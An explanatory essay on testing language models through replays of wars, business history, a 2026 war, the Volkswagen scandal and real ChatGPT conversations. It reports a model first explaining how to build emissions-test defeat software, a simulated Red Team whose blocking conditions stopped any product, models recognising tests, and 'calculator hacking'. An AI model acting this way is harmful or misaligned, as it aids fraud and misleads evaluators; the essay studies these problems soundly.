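In an early attempt to replay whole wars, *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 play the countries in the two world wars and in China's Warring States period. Each country had a profile, including its leadership, army, economy and old grievances. The countries reacted to a trigger, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, by proposing alliances, mobilising or declaring war. To discourage the models from recalling the real events, the researchers disguised the countries' names and slightly altered some facts.

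A world war broke out in every simulation. A language model could reach that result as easily by remembering the history as by reasoning, so the researchers ran two further tests on the First World War.

In one test, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of a false history in which the war never happened. The simulated war still broke out, and they concluded that the simulation may not rely on remembered history. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5's simulated wars made little sense even before this training, with Britain fighting France, for example. Also, if the model did not recognise the disguised crisis, the false history would not be expected to affect the simulation.

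In the other test, they restored the real names and told the models to replicate the historical record.

| Model | Alliances, disguised | Alliances, named | War declarations, disguised | War declarations, named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 97% | 55% | 14% |
| Claude 2 | 61% | 97% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 97% | 8% | 13% |

The score for war declarations is the number of wars that appear in both the simulation and the historical list, divided by the number that appear in either, so it penalises extra wars as well as missing ones. GPT-4 scored lower with real names because it used later information and declared nearly all the wars of 1914–1918, while the historical list stopped in early August 1914.

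Hua and colleagues take the contrast between named and disguised runs as a sign that the disguise worked, but the models in the named runs were also instructed to copy history. A model in the disguised runs could have recognised the war and still improvised because it had no such instruction. Neither test asked the models to name the war. The paper's sample profile of Britain describes a small island with large colonies and a navy bigger than the next two combined. If the disguised version kept those details, removing the name would have done little to hide the country's identity.

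Recognition could also explain the behaviour behind the paper's boldest conclusion. When the trigger said only that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened, GPT-4 still formed the same two opposing alliances in all three runs, and every country had mobilised by the fifth round. No war followed, but the researchers inferred that a conflict like the First World War was bound to come eventually. However, a model that didn't recognise the Europe of 1914 might behave the same way simply by responding to the grievances in the profiles.

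Puzzlingly, cutting Germany's army to a third of its size and tripling France's made no clear difference to when or whether the two countries went to war. The instructions mattered far more. Aggressive wording brought declarations of war in the first round, and cautious wording prevented any for ten rounds. Because the results depend so heavily on the prompt, the simulations are a poor guide to whether the real war was avoidable.

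### A company that relives fifty years

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, September 2026), a study by an independent researcher, simulates business strategy rather than war. It takes one technology company through nine periods between 1990 and 2040. In each period, departments simulated by a language model propose strategies, a "Red Team" criticizes the proposals, and a board decides what the company should become. For the six periods that start between 1990 and 2020, a judge then reveals what happened, scores the decision and records lessons for the company to use later.

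Across four runs, the company's average score was 4.3 to 10 points higher, out of 100, in the last three historical periods than in the first three. This suggests learning, but the judge also tended to find more hindsight in decisions with higher total scores. It rated hindsight on a scale where 10 means no sign of it, and this rating had a correlation of −0.58 with the total score across the 24 historical decisions, after adjustment for differences between runs.

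Ghosh offers two explanations for the correlation. The company may have improved while later periods became harder to judge cleanly, or the model may have recalled recent technology better and so picked winners more easily. The correlation could also arise without any use of memory if the judge labeled good guesses as hindsight. The same model played both the company and the judge, and its training data included the outcomes, so its rating is a judgment rather than a measurement of leakage.

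The judge also chose the facts for each briefing. One briefing for January 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, which led to the World Wide Web. The proposal was public by then, but few people in 1990 would have picked it out from thousands of other technical documents. Ghosh calls this briefing-selection leakage. Every fact in the briefing predates the decision, so the whole briefing would pass a date check, but the choice of facts depends on what came later.

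People can leak hindsight in the same way. When a service failure interrupted one run, Ghosh wrote the board's decision for 2020 by hand. In it, the board told the company to watch for a public model that worked from prompts alone and was ten times larger than Megatron, a large language model of the time. That describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released five months after the decision's supposed date.

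The company with the highest average score over the historical periods never built a product. Its Red Team set numerical conditions for every project, such as stopping unless three of ten managers confirmed a problem, and the board ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years. The scoring rules rewarded discipline and the absence of hindsight, but not the company's success. Similar rules in a crisis replay could count a model's inaction as good judgment.

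The four runs are not independent evidence. Later runs reused company names from the first, probably because the model could see the first run's records. Ghosh proposes adding periods from after the model's training cutoff, and a fictional period with an invented history of technology. The model would have no real outcome to remember in the fictional period, so any hindsight the judge reported there would be a false alarm.

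### A war that began after the training cutoff

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on a war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The models could not have read about the war in training, so they could not rely on remembered outcomes. The researchers chose 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. They also asked five open questions at every point, including whether the conflict would become a global war.

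For each question, the models received news published before that point by 12 outlets, such as Reuters and Al Jazeera. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the oldest articles were left out when the text became too long. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, wrote an analysis and gave a probability.

The study reports three main findings:

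- The models often looked past official statements to incentives and military constraints. Before the first strikes, Claude argued that the American build-up had become too large for a retreat without major concessions.
- They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics. When asked whether Britain would join the war directly, Gemini gave a markedly higher chance than Claude and GPT-5.4, apparently because it gave more weight to opposition politicians who wanted Britain to take part.
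- Their expectations changed with the news, from quick containment to a long regional conflict. None predicted a direct war between major nuclear powers.

These findings rest mainly on the researchers' own reading of the answers. They wrote in mid-March and already knew how the first weeks had gone, so hindsight could have affected which arguments impressed them. It could also have affected their choice of the 11 turning points, which drew on interviews about the moments people remembered most vividly. Someone following the news on 1 March could not have known which events would matter.

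The news collection may also have leaked later information. The paper quotes an answer from Claude, set on 28 February, that discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. An early rumour, a misplaced quotation, or a news page that changed after its publication date could explain this.

Checking the answers was also difficult because the war was still going on. The researchers waited at least a week for each event and counted it as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by then, although some events might only have been delayed. They therefore treat the 42 questions as an aid to analysis rather than a conventional benchmark. They also saved all the answers so later researchers can compare them with how the war ended.

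The study tests how well models predict what governments would do. It is a cleaner test of political forecasting than a replay of the 1962 crisis would be, but it does not show whether a model would give wise advice in a crisis.

### Disguised scandals and unnamed countries

Testers can disguise a real case whose outcome is known. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which became public in 2015. Its system predicts a chain of events that could follow from a model's advice, and the model then uses the prediction to revise that advice. In the test, a fictional head of engineering asks for software that detects an official emissions test and temporarily changes how the engine runs. The prompt leaves out the year, the company and other names.

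The model's first answer explained how to build the software. The system then predicted an investigation by regulators and a public outcry, and the revised answer strongly advised against the plan. Sun and colleagues present this as a successful prediction of what really happened.

They report no test of whether the model recognised the case, and the disguised version keeps the most distinctive detail, software that cheats on an emissions test. The model may also not have needed to recognise the case to predict an investigation, which is an obvious risk of deceiving regulators. If the scandal was in the model's training text, the first answer also shows that a model can know about a scandal and still help someone repeat it. One case cannot show whether a model is predicting an outcome or remembering it. A simple check would be to ask the model which company the prompt resembles, then repeat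 the experiment with an invented fraud in another industry.

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* uses unnamed countries for a different purpose, to test whether a model's advice changes with the countries involved. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, worked with the company Scale AI to write 400 multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The scenarios first refer to "Actor A" and "Actor B", and the researchers then substitute real countries.

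On escalation questions with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Both were more likely to recommend escalation when advising Britain and France than when advising the other countries in the comparison.

CSIS does not present the scenarios as past events, so the models have no obvious outcome to recall. It also does not report testing whether the models associate a scenario with a real crisis. The benchmark measures which options models prefer, not whether those options are wise. Swapping country names, as the benchmark does, would still be useful in a historical replay. If a model advises restraint in a scenario that names the United States and the Soviet Union, but not when the same facts involve two invented countries, the names have affected its advice. The tester would then need to find out whether the cause was memory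 of the crisis, a bias about the countries or legitimate knowledge of their weapons.

### Does contamination make models look safer?

Temporal contamination could plausibly cause replays of famous disasters to overstate how safely a model behaves. Training text about these disasters usually includes a lesson, often that someone should have been more careful. A model that recalls this lesson would pass the replay but might still make the same kind of mistake in a new situation.

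There is little direct evidence for this. None of the replays described here compared a model that had read about a crisis with an otherwise identical one that had not, so none measured how much memory improved a decision. *Frontier Autolab* comes closest, but it scored business strategy, and its only measure of hindsight was the judge's opinion. In the planted-outcome experiment with twin models, exposure to outcomes improved scores, but the task was forecasting, scored by a fixed rule. That result makes it more plausible that safety scores are inflated, but it doesn't show whether they are or by how much.

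A similar pair of models could settle the question. Suppose the copy that had read histories of certain crises chose the prudent option 80% of the time, and the other copy chose it 60% of the time. Memory would account for 20 percentage points of the first copy's apparent prudence in those crises. Testing both copies on invented crises would show whether the first had learned lessons from the histories that it could apply to new cases. If it had, some of the improvement would be real, since human advisers also learn from history.

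Ordinary safety tests provide similar evidence, with the same ambiguity. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that one safety classifier's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The public prompts may have overlapped with the classifier's training data, or the new prompts may just have been harder.

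### Replaying recent conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI described a form of replay that avoids famous events and makes predictions that later data can confirm or refute. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full method:

1. Take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed.
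2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and treat the rate of each as a forecast.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers compared the replay method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. For categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

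Nine of those 13 cases came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. The other four concerned GPT-5.4, and the replay forecasts were correct in all four. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but after the model's release, because they had improved the procedure in the meantime. When they included small changes, the replay forecasts were correct in 20 of 27 cases, and forecasts from the difficult prompts were correct in 16.

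Predicting the size of a rate was harder. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were better in eight of the 11 categories with large changes.

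Williams and colleagues do not say whether the new models had been trained on the conversations in the replay. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for "model improvements", so overlap is possible. A model that had learned from a conversation and its corrections might behave better in the replay than with new users. The forecast would then be too low.

One of the paper's comparisons partly checks whether training on old conversations distorted the results. GPT-5.4 answered old conversations from GPT-5.2's period and new ones from its own period, which it could not have trained on before release. If the test system had matched the real one, the largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A large effect from training on the old conversations should have produced a larger error, unless changes in what users asked hid it. This makes a large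 distortion less likely but does not rule out a smaller one.

The replay also looks more like real use than most safety tests do. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests, it answered yes for 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Models can probably recognise historical replays as tests too, since no real user today needs advice on how to handle the Cuban missile crisis.

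Replaying ordinary conversations provides little evidence about rare disasters, however. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues recommend separate tests for such cases, and suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.
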